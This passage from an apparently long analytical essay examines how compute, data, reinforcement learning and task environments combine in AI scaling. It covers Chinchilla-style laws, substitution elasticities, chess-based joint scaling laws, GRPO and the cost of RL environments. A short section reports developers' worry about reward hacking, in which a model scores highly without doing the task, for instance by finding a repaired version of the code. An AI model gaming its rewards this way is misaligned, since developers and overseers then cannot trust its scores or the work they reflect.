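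*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so the ratio is constant and the path is straight only if α = β. With the values above, the path bends slightly, and the ratio rises by 22% for each tenfold increase in compute.

The value of the token-to-parameter ratio is less certain. These estimates imply 59 tokens per parameter at Gopher's scale, while the Chinchilla model used 20. The replication also re-estimated the law from 240 training runs and got significantly different values for E and for β, the exponent on data. An index exists whatever those values are, but any conversion between compute and capability depends on them.

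### What the law implies about substitution

With equal exponents, Hao and Merrill's formula for σ follows directly from the form of the law. Set β = α and define capability as

Q = (A/N^α + B/D^α)^(−1/α)

This is a CES function with ρ = −α, apart from a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Since ρ = (σ−1)/σ, we get σ = 1/(1+α), which is about 0.75 at α = 0.34. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* sets the exponents equal and fits a value of 0.353 to another set of runs, which gives σ = 0.74.

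People sometimes carry this kind of number over to compute and data. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model AI firms with a CES function of those two inputs and set σ to about 0.83. They chose the value by appeal to scaling laws and didn't estimate it. Their version of the law has compute where Hoffmann's has parameters, and the swap changes the answer. Written in terms of compute and tokens, Hoffmann's law is

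L = E + A·(6D/C)^α + B/D^β

Differentiating along an isoquant gives the elasticity between compute and text when text is scarcer than in the optimal mix:

σ = 1 / (1 + α + (α+β)·u/(v−u))

Here u is α times the size term of the loss and v is β times the data term. On the optimal path, u equals v and σ is 0. This is because removing a little text there does no damage, so the exchange rate starts from zero and even a slight shift in the mix multiplies it many times over. As text becomes very scarce, u shrinks and σ rises towards 1/(1+α), or about 0.75. The elasticity between compute and data therefore varies with the mix, and with Hoffmann's exponents it is always below 0.83.

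### What happens when data stops growing

Suppose the developer with 2.43 trillion tokens can't get any more, and puts all further compute into a larger model. A forecaster who uses the one-number rule would keep predicting the loss from the optimal path.

| Compute, relative to 6 × 10^23 | Loss on the optimal path | Loss with tokens capped | Increase in balanced compute that gives the capped loss |
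|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 1.917 | 1.917 | ×1 |
| ×10 | 1.850 | 1.862 | ×6.3 |
| ×100 | 1.803 | 1.836 | ×18 |
| ×1,000 | 1.770 | 1.825 | ×31 |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, the capped model performs like a balanced one with 31 times the original compute, so the index overstates its progress by a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. If a takeoff model added 20 percentage points of tasks for each order of magnitude, it would add 60 points when the improvement in loss corresponds to only 30. The gap keeps widening as the model grows, because the data term in the loss stays fixed and the model can never match a balanced run with more than about 51 times the original compute.

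A balanced run at ×1,000 would use about 104 trillion tokens. At ×10,000 it would need about 360 trillion, more than willdepue's estimate of 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text.

The right-hand column barely depends on which fit we use. With the equal exponents of 0.353, the three increases become 6.3, 18 and 32. The assumption that the developer trains on its text only once matters more, because repeating text recovers part of the loss.

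The shape of the law is also open to question. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested it on two large grids of training runs. It was accurate in the middle of the grid but off by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance, which is where the capped runs lie. Near a loss of 1.9, a 2% error in loss corresponds to roughly a threefold error in compute, because scaling can't remove most of that loss.

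Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The formula for the optimal path doesn't change, although the fitted values do, and loss on the path still depends only on compute. On the larger held-out runs, average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one grid but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. Growing the model and the data together also lowered the loss by more than their separate effects would suggest. If that holds at larger scales, the table probably understates the damage from capped data.

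Developers also leave the path on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run. With 6 × 10^23 operations, a model a tenth of the optimal size, trained on ten times the text, has a loss of 1.979 under Hoffmann's law. A balanced run could match that with a fifth of the compute. The error comes from comparing models on different paths. If every developer overtrained to the same degree, their models would all share a new path, with its own conversion from compute to loss.

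### Why a good fit to the past proves little

It is hard to estimate σ from data in which the inputs grew together. In a CES function with equal weights, when x is 20% ahead of y, output is only 0.4% lower with σ = 0.5 than with σ = 1, a difference smaller than the noise in most benchmarks. When x is ten times y, output is more than 40% lower. Even decades of data in which the inputs stayed close to each other would therefore give a forecaster almost no basis for predicting output when one is ten times the other.

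According to Videau and colleagues, frontier labs rely almost exclusively on curves that relate loss to compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Such a curve can accurately predict loss at larger amounts of compute if the ratio stays the same, but it contains no information about loss at other ratios.

Videau and colleagues measured the interaction between model size and data by training deliberately unbalanced models. They trained the smallest models on a wide range of data quantities, and models of many sizes on very little data. On one grid, these runs used about a tenth of the compute of the full set, and their law still predicted the largest runs to within 1.5% on average. So the interaction can be measured for pretraining, at least at small scale, if someone is willing to train models that nobody would want to use.

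Even along the path, the conversion from compute to capability is uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to four published sets of training runs by the standard method. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted each set at least as well, and extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

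Part of that range arises because standard software stops before reaching the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits certified to be within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the law's errors grow with the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the runs being predicted.

*Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* (Fisher, 1969) finds that even an approximate index requires separability to hold approximately, unless the functions involved become more and more irregular as the approximation improves. An index is therefore evidence of something close to separability if it works well across all mixes of inputs, but not if it has been tested only on balanced ones.

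Evidence from farming is more encouraging for effective compute, because economists there can often use an invalid index without much harm. Shumway and Davis reviewed tests of whether economists could validly combine agricultural inputs or outputs. Of the 56 tests of combining all inputs into one index, 46% rejected the combination. But in US farm data, Shumway and Davis found that the errors from invalid indexes were small compared with those from choosing the wrong functional form or mishandling trends over time. The input mix on farms changes slowly, though, while forecasts that use effective compute extend over many orders of magnitude, and tasks and expert labour may not keep pace with chips over that range.

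### Scale-dependent improvements

Effective compute also assumes that progress splits into hardware and a software multiplier. This assumption fails if the multiplier depends on scale, as Larsen argued it does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a function of compute.

Suppose that with the old method the loss above E falls as K₀/C^γ₀, and with the new one as K₁/C^γ₁. Setting the two equal gives the number of old-method operations that match C operations with the new method. Dividing by C gives the multiplier:

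m(C) = (K₀/K₁)^(1/γ₀) · C^(γ₁/γ₀ − 1)

If the exponents γ₀ and γ₁ are equal, the multiplier is the same at every level of compute, as takeoff models assume. Otherwise it changes with scale. For example, if γ₀ = 0.10, γ₁ = 0.12 and the multiplier is 10 at 10^20 operations, it is 100 at 10^25 operations. Over that range, physical compute grows by five orders of magnitude and effective compute by six, with no improvement in the software. A forecaster who subtracts hardware growth from the total would record a tenfold gain from algorithms, and might expect such gains to continue after compute stops growing, when they would stop too.

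We can still build an index in this example by converting every run into equivalent operations with the old method and ranking the runs on that scale. But we can no longer forecast hardware and software separately and add their growth rates, because the contribution of each depends on the level of the other.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because the calculation treats the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold gain over them. Both figures are correct, so a forecaster who extends the 63% needs a reason for choosing LSTMs as the baseline.

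One of their examples concerns the expansion path. Before Hoffmann's paper, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had proposed a scaling law under which developers should put less of any extra compute into data. A developer who followed it would have drifted further from the optimal mix as budgets grew, so the benefit of switching to Hoffmann's rule also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this benefit had reached a factor of 3.7 by 2023 if developers had followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models. The accounts include this gain in algorithmic progress, although it comes from correcting the balance between two inputs.

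How much past progress depended on scale is an empirical question, but the effect could be large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a projected efficiency gain of 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, compared with 155 times with compute held at 10^18 operations.

Some methods can also become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but becomes counterproductive with enough compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges that methods suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, but its model does not include this effect.

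## How do pretraining compute and reinforcement-learning compute combine?

Takeoff models add RL operations to pretraining operations as if the two were interchangeable. Testing this assumption requires training many AI models with different amounts of each, which is too expensive at frontier scale. The most direct evidence so far comes from small language models that play chess.

### A joint scaling law from chess

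In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) fitted a law that includes both pretraining and reinforcement-learning (RL) compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as text with four tokens per move. They then taught the models to reason in chess notation by training them on examples that list several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, where a model scored 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

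Chess suits the purpose because a computer can check each move exactly and the researchers control everything in the pretraining data. The law rests on 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and RL compute from about 10^16 to 10^20 operations:

R = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − 20)

R is the share of puzzles of intermediate difficulty that the model solves in one attempt, known as pass@1. L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute. So f is the score after 10^20 RL operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted form of f is

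f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85·e^(−12.85·L)

while g rises in a straight line with the logarithms of T and N.

Models with lower pretraining loss tend to score higher at any given amount of RL compute. The rank correlation strengthens from 0.93 at 10^16 RL operations to 0.99 at 10^20, so RL does not erase differences in pretraining. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also adds roughly 1.7 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The effect of model size is smaller and less certain, between 0.4 and 1.4 points.

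Shen and colleagues also fitted f at lower levels of RL compute, which lets us work out what the law implies for different models:

| Pretraining loss | Solved after 10^18 RL operations | After 10^19 | After 10^20 | Relative increase from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 66% |
| 0.50 | 16.6% | 20.4% | 24.2% | 45% |
| 0.45 | 32.4% | 37.7% | 43.1% | 33% |

The model with a loss of 0.60 gains 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. At that rate, it would need more than a million times as much RL compute to match what the model with a loss of 0.50 achieves with 10^18. About 20 times more pretraining compute closes the same gap, if the developer splits it well between parameters and tokens. The millionfold figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how poorly RL compute substitutes for pretraining compute when the model is weak.

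### How well the law fits

To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its whole RL curve from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points, or 1.0 when they supplied the run's actual pretraining loss instead of predicting it. Leaving out every 680-million-parameter run raised the error on those runs to 4.8 points, so predictions for larger models are less reliable.

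The law predicts the overall level of a run's scores better than the shape of its curve. When pretraining loss is also predicted, the median run is fitted better by a flat line at its average score than by the predicted curve. Shen and colleagues reply that many curves are nearly flat, so even tiny errors look bad on this measure. That's fair, but it also means many of the runs contain little information about g, the part of the law that describes how the two stages interact.

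They repeated the exercise in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model, saving 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, lower loss predicted better results after RL, and more tokens predicted faster improvement. With only one model size, though, loss falls whenever tokens rise, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

### The best share for RL

Shen and colleagues used the law to predict how well training recipes would do without running them. They compared about 400 ways of dividing each budget, for model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 operations. The best share for RL rose with the budget. It was around 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model is best. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed close to the Chinchilla optimum for chess, so planning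 to do RL later hardly changed the best way to pretrain.

RL's share of compute on the best split rises as the loss nears its floor, because pretraining then adds less per order of magnitude of compute and RL adds more. On the best split, RL's share of compute equals its share of the combined gain from the same small percentage increase in both inputs. At a loss of 0.50, pretraining adds about 14 points per order of magnitude and RL about 4, so RL's share is 22%. At a loss of 0.45, the figures are about 11 and 5, so RL's share is roughly a third.

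The exact share matters little, because the score barely changes near the best split. But the range of nearly optimal shares rises with the budget, so the trend is more reliable than any particular percentage.

These results are all for pass@1. On pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt them, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute. Shen and colleagues found that RL on easy puzzles mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but also of wrong ones. The two measures therefore rank models differently, and the production function depends on which one a developer cares about.

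### Are the two kinds of compute complements?

Whether more pretraining makes the RL curve steeper or flatter depends on how we score the models. In the table above, the model with the lowest loss gains the most percentage points from RL, so the curve gets steeper with pretraining if we score models by the share solved. But the model with the highest loss gains the most in relative terms, so the curve would get flatter if we used the logarithm of that share.

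The elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't have this problem. Write p for the natural logarithm of pretraining compute and r for that of RL compute, and let subscripts mark derivatives, so that R_p is the gain from a small percentage increase in pretraining compute. The definition of σ then becomes

1/σ = 1 + [2R_pr − (R_r/R_p)·R_pp − (R_p/R_r)·R_rr] / (R_p + R_r)

If R is a straight line in both logarithms, every second derivative is zero and σ is 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. Shen's law differs from this in two ways:

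- R_pr is positive, because more pretraining steepens the RL curve. This pushes σ below 1.
- R_pp changes sign. Along the optimal pretraining path, it is positive while the loss is more than 0.078 above its floor of 0.412, which pushes σ up. Closer to the floor it is negative, which pushes σ down.

With the fitted coefficients, σ is between about 0.9 and 1 for losses from 0.45 to 0.60 and RL compute from 10^18 to 10^20, and it falls further as the loss approaches its floor. So the two kinds of compute are weak complements over this range, close to Cobb–Douglas. They are clearly not the perfect substitutes that adding up their operations would imply.

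This result comes partly from the formula. R_rr is zero because Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the part of each RL curve that had not yet levelled off, and they warn that the law holds only there. Once the curve bends, R_rr turns negative and σ falls, so we need to know what causes the bend.

### The curve that levels off

The most thorough study of the bend is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, they describe the pass rate R after compute C by an S-shaped curve:

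R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B measures efficiency, meaning how sharply the curve rises. With B = 2, which is about what the paper's best recipe achieved, the model makes 90% of its gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid.

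Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast performance over the next 50,000. The curve is therefore useful for comparing methods, since a method that performs better early on can have a lower ceiling.

Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and replacing one popular loss function with either of two newer ones also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer permitted answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Generating answers and updating the model in parallel mainly improved efficiency, as did changes to how the algorithm averages and normalises its scores.

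Changes to the training recipe don't divide neatly into those that affect the ceiling and those that affect efficiency. In one experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, although the paper's summary lists curriculum among the changes that mainly affect efficiency. When Khatri and colleagues reversed single choices in their final recipe, most of the ceilings were similar. Ceilings varied by about 0.02 across three identical runs, so small differences are weak evidence that a choice affects the ceiling.

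A second large study found no ceiling at all. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their law describes the failure rate, 1 minus the pass rate:

log(failure rate) = −k(N)·log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

Each doubling of RL compute cuts the failure rate by a fixed percentage, which depends on k. Larger models start with a lower failure rate and also learn faster, because their k is higher. But k levels off towards a maximum, K_max, as models grow, and the gains from size shrink above 32 billion parameters. On small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it used less compute per token and could therefore make more updates. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models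 with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Taken literally, this law implies that any model will eventually solve every problem. Tan and colleagues don't believe their coefficients are universal, and they note that different benchmarks improve at different rates. Their law and the S-shaped curve can both fit the period when a model is improving quickly, and the two predictions differ mainly after that. An excellent fit over that period is therefore poor evidence about whether RL compute can replace pretraining in the long run.

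### What a ceiling tells us about substitution

Even if the curve levels off, so that RL alone can't take a model beyond a ceiling, pretraining and RL are complements only for some kinds of ceiling.

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off however good the model becomes. Suppose the pass rate is PC/(1 + PC), where P is pretraining compute and C is RL compute. For any fixed P, this is the S-shaped curve with R₀ = 0, A = 1, B = 1 and C_mid = 1/P. The pass rate depends only on the product PC, so a developer can always halve pretraining compute and double RL compute without changing the result. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is therefore 1 even though the curve saturates.

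If the ceiling A rises with pretraining, the conclusion is correct and we can calculate how strong the complementarity is. Near the top of the curve, the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B). If B and C_mid stay roughly constant, σ then approaches 1/(1+B), which is one third when B = 2. The derivation is the same as the one that gives 1/(1+α) for parameters and tokens. When σ is one third, a developer who falls behind on pretraining can't catch up by doing more RL.

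Shen and colleagues have the best evidence that the ceiling on RL performance depends on pretraining. They trained ten of their 20-million-parameter models with RL for long enough to estimate each model's ceiling, using the same puzzles, scoring and RL method but different amounts of pretraining. The ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss explained 90% of that variation in a linear fit. But these are ten runs of a tiny model, and similar estimates for larger models would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

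The set of tasks can also limit improvement. Once a model has learned everything it can from its problems, more RL compute won't improve it, whatever its pretraining. In that case compute and tasks are the complements. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *IsoCompute Playbook* that we should expect saturation whenever the base model and the problem set are both fixed. In their experiments, more attempts per problem helped up to a point, but 2,048 attempts did no better than 512. Tan and colleagues found that a model could reuse each problem 25 times without harm but overfitted at 100.

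Low-quality tasks may also explain disappointing results at the frontier. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* discusses the claim that AI companies have scaled up RL compute with low-quality environments and will see a jump in capability once they get good ones. The essay expresses scepticism about the jump. If the claim were right, some of the apparent limits of RL compute would be due to the tasks.

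Finally, the reinforcement-learning method can set the ceiling on performance. In Khatri's experiment, more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling by nine points with the same pretrained model and problems. Someone who had measured only the lower ceiling might have attributed it to the pretrained model, when the cause was numerical error.

None of these studies varied both pretraining and the task set, so we can't separate the causes. I think the chess ceilings make it likely that pretraining and RL become strong complements late in an RL run. How late depends on the tasks and the method, and nobody outside the companies knows the answer for frontier models.

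### RL compute is several inputs too

The joint law treats RL compute as one number, but a developer has to divide it between generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held the total roughly fixed and varied the split, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When simple rules graded the attempts, a 3-billion-parameter model got its best training reward with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a second AI model graded each step of the reasoning, the best share was about 44%, mostly because the grader used part of the compute.

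Wilhelm and Kao also report that the best division depends on the goal. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems was often highest when a large share of the compute went to updates, even when an AI model was the grader. This evidence is weaker because the best accuracies under the five reward systems lay between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 problems, and chance alone produces differences of that size. Wilhelm and Kao also trained only small add-on components instead of the full models.

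Cheng and colleagues found something similar with full training runs. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off, and extra attempts could not replace successive updates. So RL compute works as a single index only if developers divide it sensibly. Pretraining compute likewise works as a single index only near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Dividing an RL budget badly could make the return to RL look low.

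### Ord's case that RL scales badly

The studies above mostly concern small models. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), instead starts from charts that OpenAI published about its own reasoning models. Ord argues that RL yields far less per order of magnitude than pretraining does, in four steps:

1. For OpenAI's o1, using 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%.
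2. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more. The curve for o3 agrees, rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.
3. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute.
4. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so matching 100 times more pretraining takes about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

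Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. RL has still been worthwhile, Ord explains, because companies started with almost no RL compute. If RL compute grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had already reached parity between the two in July 2025. Ord expected one or two more jumps that needed little extra compute, after which progress would depend mainly on letting models think for longer.

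By Ord's numbers, one order of magnitude of pretraining compute is worth three of RL compute, so in a Cobb–Douglas production function the exponent on pretraining is three times the exponent on RL. The best split then gives RL a quarter of the compute. This is in line with the chess result, although the agreement may be a coincidence. Spending a lot of compute on RL can therefore make sense even if its scaling is "breathtakingly inefficient," as Ord calls it.

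The same function explains why early reasoning training was so compute-efficient. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, an extra RL operation improves capability as much as about 33 extra pretraining operations. When the two amounts are equal, it improves capability only a third as much as one extra pretraining operation. While RL compute is very small, RL can therefore produce a small gain per tenfold increase in compute and still produce a large gain per operation.

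### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument but doubts the factor of 10,000. That figure comes from slopes read off a few data points, and outsiders don't know the details behind them. Better training methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's comparison, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. If the slope doubled for frontier models, Ord's factor of a million would become a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of total costs.

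The third step of the argument is also weak. One of the two estimates of the exchange rate comes from a 2021 study of board games, and the other from 2023, before companies had released reasoning models. Any error in that rate becomes an error in an exponent used to calculate the final figure.

Ord had suggested that RL scales poorly because it extracts very little information from each operation. His earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. An RL attempt graded only as right or wrong gives at most 1 bit in total, even if it runs to thousands of tokens.

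A commenter on *How well does RL scale*, the version of Ord's argument posted online in October 2025, pointed out that this can't be the whole explanation. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. The slope falls only if efficiency gets worse during training. Ord agreed, and the two worked out one way that might happen. If answers get longer in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope.

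The commenter suspected that overfitting to a limited set of tasks was another cause, which would fade as companies spent more on data. They guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, rather than three times as many. In the same Cobb–Douglas function, this raises RL's best share to between 33% and 40%.

Another commenter argued that the comparison leaves out the things RL environments can teach models that natural text can't. To illustrate, even if 5% were the best RL share for skills that either stage can teach, a company might spend 70% on RL because the skills that only RL can teach matter more. This is a good point, because AIME measures a skill that pretraining also improves. Ord's exchange rate, like any single σ for "capability", may not hold for skills that text barely covers.

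In reply to a related objection, Ord argued that most of RL's benefit comes from making longer reasoning worthwhile, so users still have to pay for the extra thinking. Epoch AI largely agrees, and adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If Ord is right, RL compute and inference compute are complements, and the measured return to RL depends on how long the model is allowed to think during the test.

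### From small experiments to frontier models

The chess law covers up to 10^20 operations of RL, while Ord puts the pretraining of models like o3 at about 10^25. That gap is too large to extrapolate the law across safely, and Shen and colleagues advise against it. Loss also falls much faster with extra data in chess than in text, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28. The returns to pretraining therefore diminish sooner in chess, and the best RL share probably rises faster with the budget than it would for a language model.

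Khatri's largest run is closer to industrial practice. It used 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for the RL training of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, and its chips were newer. So the S-shaped curve has held at the scale of a real product from early 2025. But nearly all the problems were in mathematics, with some in code, and a program could check each answer. Frontier companies now also train models on long tasks with tools, where each attempt takes more compute and the score is less reliable.

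Skills learned through RL on one subject may not carry over to others. Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved other mathematics benchmarks but did almost nothing for code or science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A scaling law fitted to one subject may therefore be of little use for predicting the results of RL across many subjects at once.

Companies divide compute between pretraining and RL too differently for their choices to settle how the two combine. R1-Zero's RL training used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, while Grok 4 appears from xAI's chart to have used roughly equal amounts. A forecaster can reasonably conclude from the small experiments that RL works better on a better-pretrained model and that returns to RL compute level off when everything else is fixed. The 28% share and the σ of 0.9 to 1 come from small chess models,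 so I wouldn't use either in a takeoff model without a wide range around it.

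## How far can extra compute make up for scarce data and environments?

The main studies of RL scaling kept the set of tasks fixed, so they say little about what happens when good tasks run short. The training algorithm itself provides part of the answer. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RL algorithm, a model makes a group of attempts at one task and a grader gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0. In the version that *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses, the credit for attempt i is

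A_i = r_i − (average score of the group)

where r_i is the attempt's own score. Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. If every attempt gets the same score, all the credits are zero, which is why a task that the model always passes or always fails wastes the compute spent on it.

When the model passes a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both a success and a failure is

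1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | Informative groups, 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 40% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% | 99% |

For hard tasks, the number of attempts needed to see a success grows roughly as 1/p, where p is the pass rate. A developer can use extra compute to make more attempts at a task that is too hard, but a pass rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many attempts, and no number is enough if the pass rate is zero. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the same formula to reserve full-strength training for tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80%.

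A single success is also weak evidence about what the model did right. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the variance of what the model learns from its successes is proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of successes in the group. This helps explain the minimum pass rate of 2–3% that Barber and Denain heard about, also expressed as at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might also drop a task at a 70% pass rate, probably because the model has more to learn from harder tasks. The formula doesn't explain that choice, since almost every group is still informative at that rate.

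Extra attempts may not help when a model is very unlikely to try the right answer. In an experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model was trained with GRPO to enter a passcode of three colours. When the code was green-blue-red, training on groups of 16 attempts raised the success rate from 60% to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the rate stayed at zero. The two codes were the same length, but the model was much less likely to try the second. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, whereas a learner that kept a list of failed codes would eventually have found the right one.

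*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested the opposite case, web-browsing tasks that a small model had already mastered, and none of 18 RL runs beat the starting model. On tasks with room for improvement, the same recipe gained 12 to 22 percentage points in five of six runs. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) also reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts fail. That is weaker evidence, because a better model fails fewer problems anyway.

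Developers can make some otherwise impossible tasks learnable by giving the model the start of a solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* did this for a set of hard problems. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of them within 16 attempts, and many of the others became learnable with this help. But the method needs a reference solution for each problem, so it substitutes one kind of data for another.

### Quality control and prices

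A pass rate of 0% may also mean that the task is broken. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that developers don't want such tasks unless a second person has solved them without seeing the answer. If the tasks are sound, a mix of difficulties is useful. One interviewee suggested including tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable as the model improves on the others.

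Most interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A model fixing a bug might look up the solution or find the repaired code in a later version of the project. Suppliers need many rounds of revision to prevent this. One founder said finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Some interviewees sell environments and have a reason to stress how hard the work is. But a researcher at a newer AI lab described the same problem from the buyer's side, including the difficulty of making sure contractors don't simply use a language model.

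Extra compute does harm when the task is bad enough. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, quotes former Google researcher Auriel Wright's warning that broken environments make models worse. If a grader rewards a shortcut, more attempts give the model more chances to find it. Such faults are common even in well-known tasks. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on AI data companies, reports that a check of 138 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found serious problems in 59.4%.

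Environments cost more than tasks but last longer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that a copied website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. *The data industry is still immature* gives a second-hand figure of over $1 million for some environments, which I treat with caution.

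Such an environment can support hundreds of tasks. If its cost is spread over 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to each and the Slack copy adds $1,500. That can be a large addition, since the task itself usually costs $200–2,000. A few tasks cost $20,000, mainly in complex software engineering.

### Mechanize's calculation

How much a developer should pay for a task depends on how much compute it will spend on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this in August 2025 for Mechanize, which sells RL environments:

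1. In their experience, an attempt at a frontier task already produced about 100,000 tokens. Epoch AI had found that such transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000 tokens a year later.
2. xAI charged $15 per million tokens of output from its Grok 4 model. They treated this price as the value of the compute, since a developer could have sold it to customers instead. One attempt then costs $7.50.
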